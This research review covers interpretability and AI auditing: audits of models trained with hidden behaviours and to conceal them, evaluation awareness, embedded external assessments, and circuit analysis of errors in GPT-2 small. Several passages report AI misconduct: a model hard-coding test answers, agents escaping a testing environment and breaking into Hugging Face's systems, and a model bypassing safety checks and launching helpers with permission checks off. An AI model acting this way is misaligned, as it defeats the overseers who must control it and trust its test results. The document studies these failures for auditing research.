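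*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts through an API did not. The API-only team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two mattered. An auditor who finds text about reward hacking in the training data may not need to look inside the model.

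Later work suggests that auditors with internal tools can sometimes do without the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. AI agents that used the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

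### Internal tools and better prompts

One model with one fault is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B twice, once with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and once with 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained every model not to confess the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

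The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is fairly generous. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
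| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by getting many varied outputs from the model, without using its internals. Having the model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned from documents, and found the behaviour more than 80% of the time. These models may have been writing more text like their training documents, in which case the tool was partly a way to search the training data without access to it.

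Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five internal tools. With the weaker concealment, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents, but success stayed at about 34% on the models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment, the tools lowered the agent's success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Some successes don't show up in the averages. In one set of models, the agent using only chat discovered the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But with each of two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15.

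An auditor can also find the right feature and still miss the fault. One model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a very good clue, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have understood the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect such gaps to narrow as agents improve.

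Internal evidence is much more convincing when an auditor already has examples of the fault. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. It then looked for features in transcripts where the objective was visible. The features were on average 5 to 22 times as active there as in control transcripts. Suppressing them while the model generated its answer reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%, but suppressing them only while it processed the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. This is good causal evidence about the features, but finding them required transcripts in which the auditor could already see the planted behaviour.

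### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. Its system samples a model's answers to many prompts, flags unexpected ones, and edits the prompts to find out what causes them.

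In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short computer function and gave the wrong range for its return values in 26 of 30 attempts. When the experimenters renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had apparently caused the error. An auditor could run this experiment through an API, and a complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

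Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether internal tools would help an AI agent predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. They tried sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of the three worked better than reading the transcript alone on either of the two main models. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, but they misled the agent or missed the relevant information often enough to cancel out the benefit.

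One likely reason is that the tools show what is present but seldom what caused what. Their outputs almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the thing the edit would change, but for edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked the two only 0.6% of the time, so the agent had to guess at the connection. The experiment excluded activation patching and other interventions because they could have come close to testing the edit instead of predicting its effect. The result therefore counts against reading activations more than against localisation in general.

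Written descriptions of activations can also be wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested them on auditing tasks such as detecting that a model had silently made something up. Every score improved early in the autoencoders' training, but longer training made some of the auditing scores worse. Bazzani and Mossing also developed changes that reduced the number of false claims. An auditor who quotes such a description as evidence still needs to confirm it another way.

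### When access to internals matters

How much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to act as auditors and varied each one's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make, and its size.

In one task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people on average. Seeing the classifier's internals hardly helped, because the answer depends only on its outputs. Making more queries helped much more.

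Seeing more than the final prediction did help when the developer might be cheating, because a consistent set of activations is harder to fake than a single answer. In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. An auditor who could also see the classifier's raw score and hidden layers averaged about 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

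The third task was to detect lies by four language models. The auditor scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 example transcripts but no internal access. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper layers added very little.

These detectors were trained on models that had been told to lie. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data, and on one kind it was close to chance. This is a serious problem for an auditor, who usually wants to find a kind of failure that nobody has labelled yet.

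### Internal evidence in current audits

AI companies already use internal evidence when they assess their own models before release. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic picked out features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. It kept the training transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active, grouped them, and had people read them. This can reveal incidents nobody was looking for, but only if they involve one of the chosen concepts.

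The most distinctive use of localisation is to check whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. Behavioural tests can't easily settle this, because a model looks better when it hides its suspicion better. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's activations suggested awareness of a test in 6.8% of turns in Anthropic's behavioural audit, but its words did so in only 1.1%. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear.

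A model can suspect a test without acting any differently, so these figures don't show that the test results were misleading. A better check, which uses the same idea as ablation, is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and repeat the audit. Anthropic's February 2026 system card has a section on this. A developer can do it easily, but an outsider with only an API can't.

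Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the analysis of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, next to checks for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic uses the analysis there mainly to check the behavioural evidence.

Outside auditors are only starting to get this kind of access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, with the stated aims of monitoring and debugging training runs and improving alignment. They will publish some findings, but their main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Either way,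 Goodfire, the assessor that relies most on localisation, will mostly be answering OpenAI's questions.

Transluce has a task closer to an ordinary audit. In a six-week pilot, it will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, their unedited written reasoning, many past transcripts and some internal tests. The list doesn't mention weights or activations. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models available only inside OpenAI. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

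Transluce says this is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The work has barely begun, so there are no findings yet to judge it by.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that auditors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, which is a sensible approach when they don't know which failure to look for. At OpenAI, one such claim is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. This claim gives the auditor a standard to check against, and it covers what the company did as well as what the model does.

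### From a component to a responsible party

Finding the component that carried a failure doesn't show an auditor who was responsible for it. A component isn't an agent, so it can't be responsible for anything. For a person to be responsible, they must have put the component there, allowed it to develop, or used the model despite it.

An auditor can learn little about who is to blame for the planted dessert advertisements from the component alone. The features would look much the same whether an engineer was paid to add the advertisements or they came from purchased data that nobody checked. We would blame the engineer in the first case, but in the second we would probably blame whoever sold the data, whoever failed to check it, or both. The auditor needs purchase records and training logs to tell the cases apart.

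Sometimes the most important cause is outside the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that invented a file name when it needed one to use a tool. A standing instruction told it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. The business that wrote the rule could have prevented the failure by changing it. The developer could perhaps have prevented it too, by training the model to break such a rule rather than make something up. Finding the attention heads that respond to the rule wouldn't help us decide between them.

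In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A complete account of the circuits that planned the break-in would not explain why the agents could get out of the testing environment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every use of it, as on the model itself.

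According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation of the break-in was by three researchers, who spent six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. More access to the model and more freedom to choose the questions would both have helped them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors continuously examine a company's monitoring, security controls and permissions, as well as the alignment of its models.

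### A lapse or a trained disposition

A defender of localisation can reply that the kind of failure still matters. If a model deletes a log file by mistake, the developer may have had no warning. But if it deletes the file because training has given it a stable tendency to hide what it does, the developer had a better chance of noticing and more reason to delay release. The two cases can look identical from outside, but internal evidence might distinguish them.

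*Section 4a*, another summary from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, offers some support for this. It reports that Anthropic regularly found internal representations of breaking rules, concealment and manipulation while the model was doing something it shouldn't. These appeared even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. Such activity makes it less likely that the behaviour was an innocent mistake.

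Finding a representation of rule-breaking doesn't by itself show that a model chose to break a rule, because a model that noticed the rule and decided to follow it would presumably have one too. The auditor should check whether the representation is more active when the model breaks the rule than when it considers breaking it and refuses, then suppress the representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

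Counting how often a failure happens takes less work than localising it, and can show that the failure is systematic without access to the model's internals, as it did for Gemma's coding error. But a rare failure isn't necessarily a lapse, because a disposition may have a rare trigger. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues included a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped, even though internal evidence ought to be most useful when ordinary conversations would seldom reveal the trigger. A prompting tool found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker concealment.

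Even a clear finding that a model has a disposition doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks or launching helper agents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. That is reassuring about the model's aims, but training that rewarded finished tasks could have produced the habit of bypassing permission checks to finish them.

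To investigate that, an auditor would need to know when the habit appeared. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covers selected versions of models saved during training, relevant training data and records of changes to the training. With that access, an auditor could look for a suspect feature in each saved version and find the first one in which suppressing the feature changes the behaviour. That would date the habit, and the auditor could then check the records to see what the developer had changed just before that point and who had made the decision.

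## Does a localised circuit help us understand errors?

A circuit is meant to show how a network produces a behaviour, but it may not show how the network goes wrong. Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it preserves the model's performance, and in many tasks almost all of the model's answers are correct.

Suppose a proposed braking circuit consists of only the detector, bias and encoder (A, B and D), with the suppressing head, C, held at its usual value of −0.5. On the normal input, both the circuit and the full car brake. When the detector falls to 0.5, both fail to brake. But when C strengthens to −0.9 in the car, the car fails to brake while the circuit still brakes, because its C stays at −0.5 and the sum is 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.3. If the car seldom fails, the circuit will match it on nearly every drive. Yet anyone using this circuit to explain the second kind of failure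 could not identify C under any criterion, because C is not one of the circuit's components.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, the most direct test so far, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found this problem in most of the circuits they checked from real models.

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang and colleagues' main task was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is "Sara". They compared only the model's scores for the two names and counted the higher-scoring name as its answer, so every error was a choice of the subject, here Courtney. The model made 884 such errors on 100,000 test prompts.

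They scored each circuit on two measures:

- Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives.
- Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives.

Both measures compare the circuit with the model, not with the correct answer. If the model wrongly outputs Courtney and the circuit outputs Sara, the circuit has failed to reproduce what the model did.

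The table shows the results under mean ablation. Faithfulness is the usual measure based on the logit difference, where 1 is ideal.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

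The hand-found circuit scores very well on the usual measure, but it gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong, so it fails to reproduce most of the model's errors. These failures barely affect overall agreement because the model's errors are so rare. A rule that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts, slightly more than the hand-found circuit, which agrees on about 98.8%.

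All three automated methods searched for circuits whose outputs matched the model's, including on prompts the model got wrong, but the circuits they found did not reproduce most of its errors.

The results depended on the replacement values, as they do for other measures of circuits. When Zhang and colleagues used values from prompts with three different names instead of averages, the hand-found circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose to 40.6%, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. When they used constants trained to make the circuit match the model, the circuit reproduced only 10.0% of the errors.

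### Where the gap shrinks

The gap varies by task. In the docstring task, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 names. It chose wrongly on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, a circuit of eight heads found by hand reproduced 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors, a gap of 41.3 points. When the ablation used values from altered prompts instead of means, the gap fell to 8.2 points, mainly because the circuit reproduced only 47.2% of the correct answers.

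An EAP-IG circuit for the same task had no such gap. It reproduced 65.6% of the model's right answers and 69.4% of its errors, so it still disagreed with the model on about a third of prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested six combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using multiple-choice science questions and subtraction. Errors were much more common on the harder science questions, making up 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit for one small model, Gemma-2 2B. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still reproduced 80.3% of right answers but only 54.4% of errors, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain the gap.

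The circuits for this combination did well on the benchmark's CMD measure, scoring 0.055, where 0 is best. But CMD is based on an average across prompts and gives most weight to large circuits, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a small circuit reproduces particular errors.

Giving errors half of the total weight during the search raised ACDC's error agreement on indirect object identification from 9.3% to 37.0%, but reduced its correct agreement from 98.7% to 91.0%.

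Another possible explanation is that when the model makes an error, it tends to score the wrong answer only slightly above the right one. Any slight difference between the circuit and the model could then reverse the choice. To test this, the experimenters compared errors only with right answers that had similarly small margins.

For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder science questions, close calls seem to explain why a circuit reproduces right answers more often than errors. A circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the close right answers. Close calls don't explain the gap for indirect object identification, where the hand-found circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers but only 14.8% of the matched errors. If that circuit were merely imprecise, it should have reversed close right answers about as often as close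 wrong ones. It seems instead to lack something that pushes the model towards the wrong name.

### Restoring the missing heads

To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to the circuit found by hand. The same head can do different things at different places in a sentence, so they treated each head at each type of position as a separate candidate, which gave 3,574 possible additions. The search rewarded reproducing the model's errors and penalised losing right answers or adding many parts. It selected 63 additions to the original 26 heads.

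They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2% for the smaller circuit, and 98.93% of its correct answers, down from 99.34%. This amounts to 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers reproduced.

With only two possible names, anything that favours the subject will reproduce some errors by chance, so the result needs controls. Random additions with a similar structure raised error agreement to between 17.3% and 41.3%. Adding a constant to the subject's score, chosen to give about the same correct agreement, gave 20.4%. The selected heads produced far higher error agreement than either control, which is good evidence that they carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

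The improvement also appeared when the experimenters used values from altered prompts instead of averages. In that test, error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. On another 5,200 prompts, however, correct agreement under mean ablation fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5 points the experimenters had originally allowed.

Explaining the errors took many more components than explaining the successes. The model gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong, but the search more than tripled the size of the circuit and still missed a quarter of the errors. This is a problem for attempts to explain a failure by naming a few components.

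### How the model picks the wrong name

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier position, then copies most from the positions whose keys best match the query. In the circuit found by hand, "name mover" heads copy a name into the output. "Inhibition" heads respond to the name that appears twice and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers copy the other name. Negative name movers lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

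Zhang and colleagues examined the 137 newly reproduced errors and traced two computations that the original circuit had left out.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, the bone, to the inhibition heads. This changes the signal the inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then copy "Courtney" instead of "Sara". When the experimenters inserted only the changed inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

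They also replaced the object information in the original prompt with that from a matching sentence about a snack, and changed nothing else. This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the inhibition signal fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely, but not entirely, through the inhibition heads. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters.

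The other computation changes how the model represents the correct name. Five heads in the first layer write information at that name's position, and this information later changes the keys there. Ordinary name movers then copy the correct name less, and negative name movers attend to it more. Both effects favour the wrong name. Inserting the changed keys at the correct name's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while changing the keys only at other positions reproduced none.

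Since 120 and 35 add up to 155, at least 18 of the errors must be reproducible by either change alone. For those prompts, we can't determine which change was "the" cause by reproducing the error.

Even after this tracing, the right component to name depends on which contrast we want to explain. The object information explains why the model failed with a bone but not with a snack, while the heads that the original circuit omitted explain why that circuit got the prompt right when the model didn't.

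Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tasks and settings they tested. They studied only one circuit and one extension of it in detail, so the same two computations may not explain errors elsewhere. They also regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, since a circuit might give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

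That last possibility is serious because several different circuits can reproduce a behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

A network can compute XOR in more than one way, using different steps to get the same outputs. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second isn't, then check the reverse, and combine the results.

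The experimenters ran every possible part of the network with everything else deleted and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activity. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. For a match to count as perfect, changing a step in the algorithm had to have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

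Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The search accepted any circuit that worked, even one with unnecessary parts, so some of the 85 may differ only trivially. The two algorithms that passed the causal test are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

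Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A richer behaviour may therefore rule out more candidates, and errors are part of a model's behaviour. The XOR network made no errors, so error agreement couldn't have ruled out any of its 85 circuits. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits score similarly on right answers (99.1% and 98.3%) but very differently on errors (41.7% and 11.4%).

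Whether we need a unique explanation depends partly on its purpose. Uniqueness matters little for repairing the network, but someone who wants to know what steps it took can't accept two explanations that describe different steps.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

Some methods also produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. The error came from running very many tests without correcting for chance findings.

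Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing, even though the network had learned nothing.

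A random network scrambles its input but doesn't necessarily destroy the information in it, so a probe can still detect traces of words like "terrible". The probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

The paper proposes comparing each result with what the same method finds in random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

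With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a trained network has to beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

This test was applied to probes on trained BERT, using 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer predicted the reviews' sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. In a second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and only the middle layers passed. The test is strict with so few random networks, and later layers showed a rising trend for sentiment, so the first result doesn't mean that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

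A probe that predicts when a model will fail may only be detecting that hard inputs look different from easy ones. To show that the activity the probe reads contributes to the failure, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the output changes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes the effect of replacing a component's output from the claim that the mechanism is located in that component. The effect has a definite value because the network and the intervention are fully specified, but whether the mechanism is located there may have no definite answer. If two parallel pathways can each produce a behaviour, a circuit that contains either one will pass the usual tests.

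### Location and mechanism

Some researchers think that finding the right components still isn't an explanation. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard philosophical account on which a mechanism consists of parts, what those parts do, and how they are organised. The paper argues that many interpretability studies supply only the parts. For example, researchers may find a neuron that affects a behaviour without identifying what operation the neuron performs.

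Neuroscientists had this problem earlier, when they for a long time knew which brain areas were involved in processing speech but had no theory of the steps that speech processing requires. Once they had that theory, they understood the areas' functions much better. Vilas and colleagues recommend working at several levels at once: what the system is doing and why, what algorithm it uses, and which parts carry out each step. Findings at one level then limit what is plausible at the others.

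They suggest this could explain why finding where a model carries a fact didn't tell researchers where to edit it. The researchers may have misunderstood what those layers were doing because nobody had set out step by step how the model produced the fact. That is plausible, but a complete mechanism might not have identified the best edit either, since changes elsewhere can override the mechanism.

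By this standard, Zhang and colleagues' list of 63 additions gives only a location. In their tracing, object information changes the inhibition signal, which changes the name movers' queries and therefore the name they copy. This comes much closer to a mechanism, but we still don't know what it is about the bone that starts the chain.

A team can answer some questions about a failure without understanding the whole mechanism. The braking team can learn that the suppressing head matters by switching it off, but to predict which drives will fail next month, it needs to know what makes C strengthen.

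### Explanations waiting in the model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic about what there is to find. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that a network that generalises well already contains an explanation of its behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call the ideal version of this the "ur-explanation", and hold that interpretability researchers uncover it rather than merely invent an explanation that fits the behaviour.

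They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if it also matches the model's activity at each layer. Two XOR algorithms with identical outputs would have the same behavioural faithfulness, but might differ in explanatory faithfulness.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument comes from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make very accurate predictions about new cases, which would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. They apply this reasoning both to networks and to explanations of networks. Networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, so their internal representations probably correspond to real things. If a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activity at every layer and holds up under interventions, it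 probably matches what the network is doing.

The first step offers less support when the network makes an error, because it relies on the network's success as evidence that the network has captured something real. The second step still applies, because an explanation could predict a network's errors very accurately. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation predicted each wrong answer, and the activity behind it, without resembling the actual process.

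They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this doesn't obviously follow. The argument gives us reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly right, but it doesn't rule out other equally successful explanations. The XOR results are evidence against uniqueness, at least in toy networks. A defender of uniqueness could reply that those tests didn't require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal activity, and that a stricter test would leave fewer candidates.

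Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we can, in one sense, always explain a network's output completely by listing every calculation it performs on the input, which amounts to a proof that it gives that output. This list is perfectly faithful but far too long to help anyone, so a useful explanation has to leave things out. They accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee that it is safe.

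### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how complete an understanding to aim for. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress on "proxy tasks", tasks with clear results that stand in for a larger goal. The team said near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach".

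The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests but had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted an internal direction for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They learned something important without fully explaining how the model recognises a test. Nanda notes that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

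Sparse autoencoders also disappointed the team. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity, but found the improvements hard to interpret. It learned much more by testing predictions. For example, it expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of understanding networks fully. It compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until the program works again. Such a fix may stop working at any time without anyone knowing why. Fuller understanding is more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program and notice several wrong assumptions at once.

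The original circuit for indirect object identification has more than two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the layers between them. Newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and people can often understand one in a day. But these circuits come from new models trained to have few connections. We don't know whether this training approach would work on models that people already use.

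One reply to the essay was that no person could hold in mind all the detail in a modern AI system, because it has absorbed so much of the detail of the world. Even to answer a single question about the model, a researcher has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would change the answer. The extra heads behind GPT-2 small's errors are a good example, because many researchers had studied this circuit closely for years.

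The ambitious and pragmatic camps could both use error agreement. The ambitious essay proposes judging a circuit by whether the model still performs well when only that circuit is left intact, but a circuit can pass this test without reproducing most of the model's errors. For pragmatists, a good proxy task would be predicting which new inputs a model will get wrong and what it will answer. This task has a clear result and is hard to do well by explaining only the model's successes.

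The dispute matters more for planning a research field than for explaining a single failure. A team can understand why a car didn't brake one night without understanding everything else the car does, but it can't be sure in advance how much of the rest it will need to understand.

### Can an explanation be both selective and faithful?

Even if the best explanation depends on what people want, it can still be faithful to the network, because people's interests determine which question is asked, while the correct answer to that question depends on the network. The choice among causes isn't arbitrary for the same reason.

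*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise. To set up an interpretability task, researchers choose a set of causal questions about the network, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and a way to measure mistakes. They can then score each explanation:

error of an explanation = average, over the questions, of the distance between its answer and the network's actual answer

The researchers' goals influence all three choices. Once those choices are made, it is a matter of fact which explanation has the lowest error, though there may be ties.

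The results for GPT-2 small fit this description well. The 26-head circuit is a very good explanation if the questions cover only prompts that the model gets right, and the 63 additions then seem unnecessary. The larger circuit is much better when the questions also cover errors. Neither assessment is biased, but an answer based only on correct prompts misleads someone who asked about errors.

Explanations can differ because they answer different questions or because they give conflicting answers to the same question. If one engineer names the bias and another names the detector, they may be answering different questions, and both can be right. But if two researchers ask the same question about an XOR network and describe different steps, they disagree. They need to run a further test or acknowledge that their evidence doesn't settle the disagreement.

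An engineer should therefore check that a circuit reproduces the failure before choosing a component from it. In the braking example, no component chosen from A, B and D could explain a failure that C caused.

Even a correct choice of component can mislead if people treat it as a complete explanation. Replacing the object information corrected the answer on 107 of the 137 traced prompts, so this information made the difference in those cases. But it does not explain why GPT-2 small gets names wrong in general, because it leaves out the other 30 traced prompts and every error that the larger circuit still fails to reproduce.
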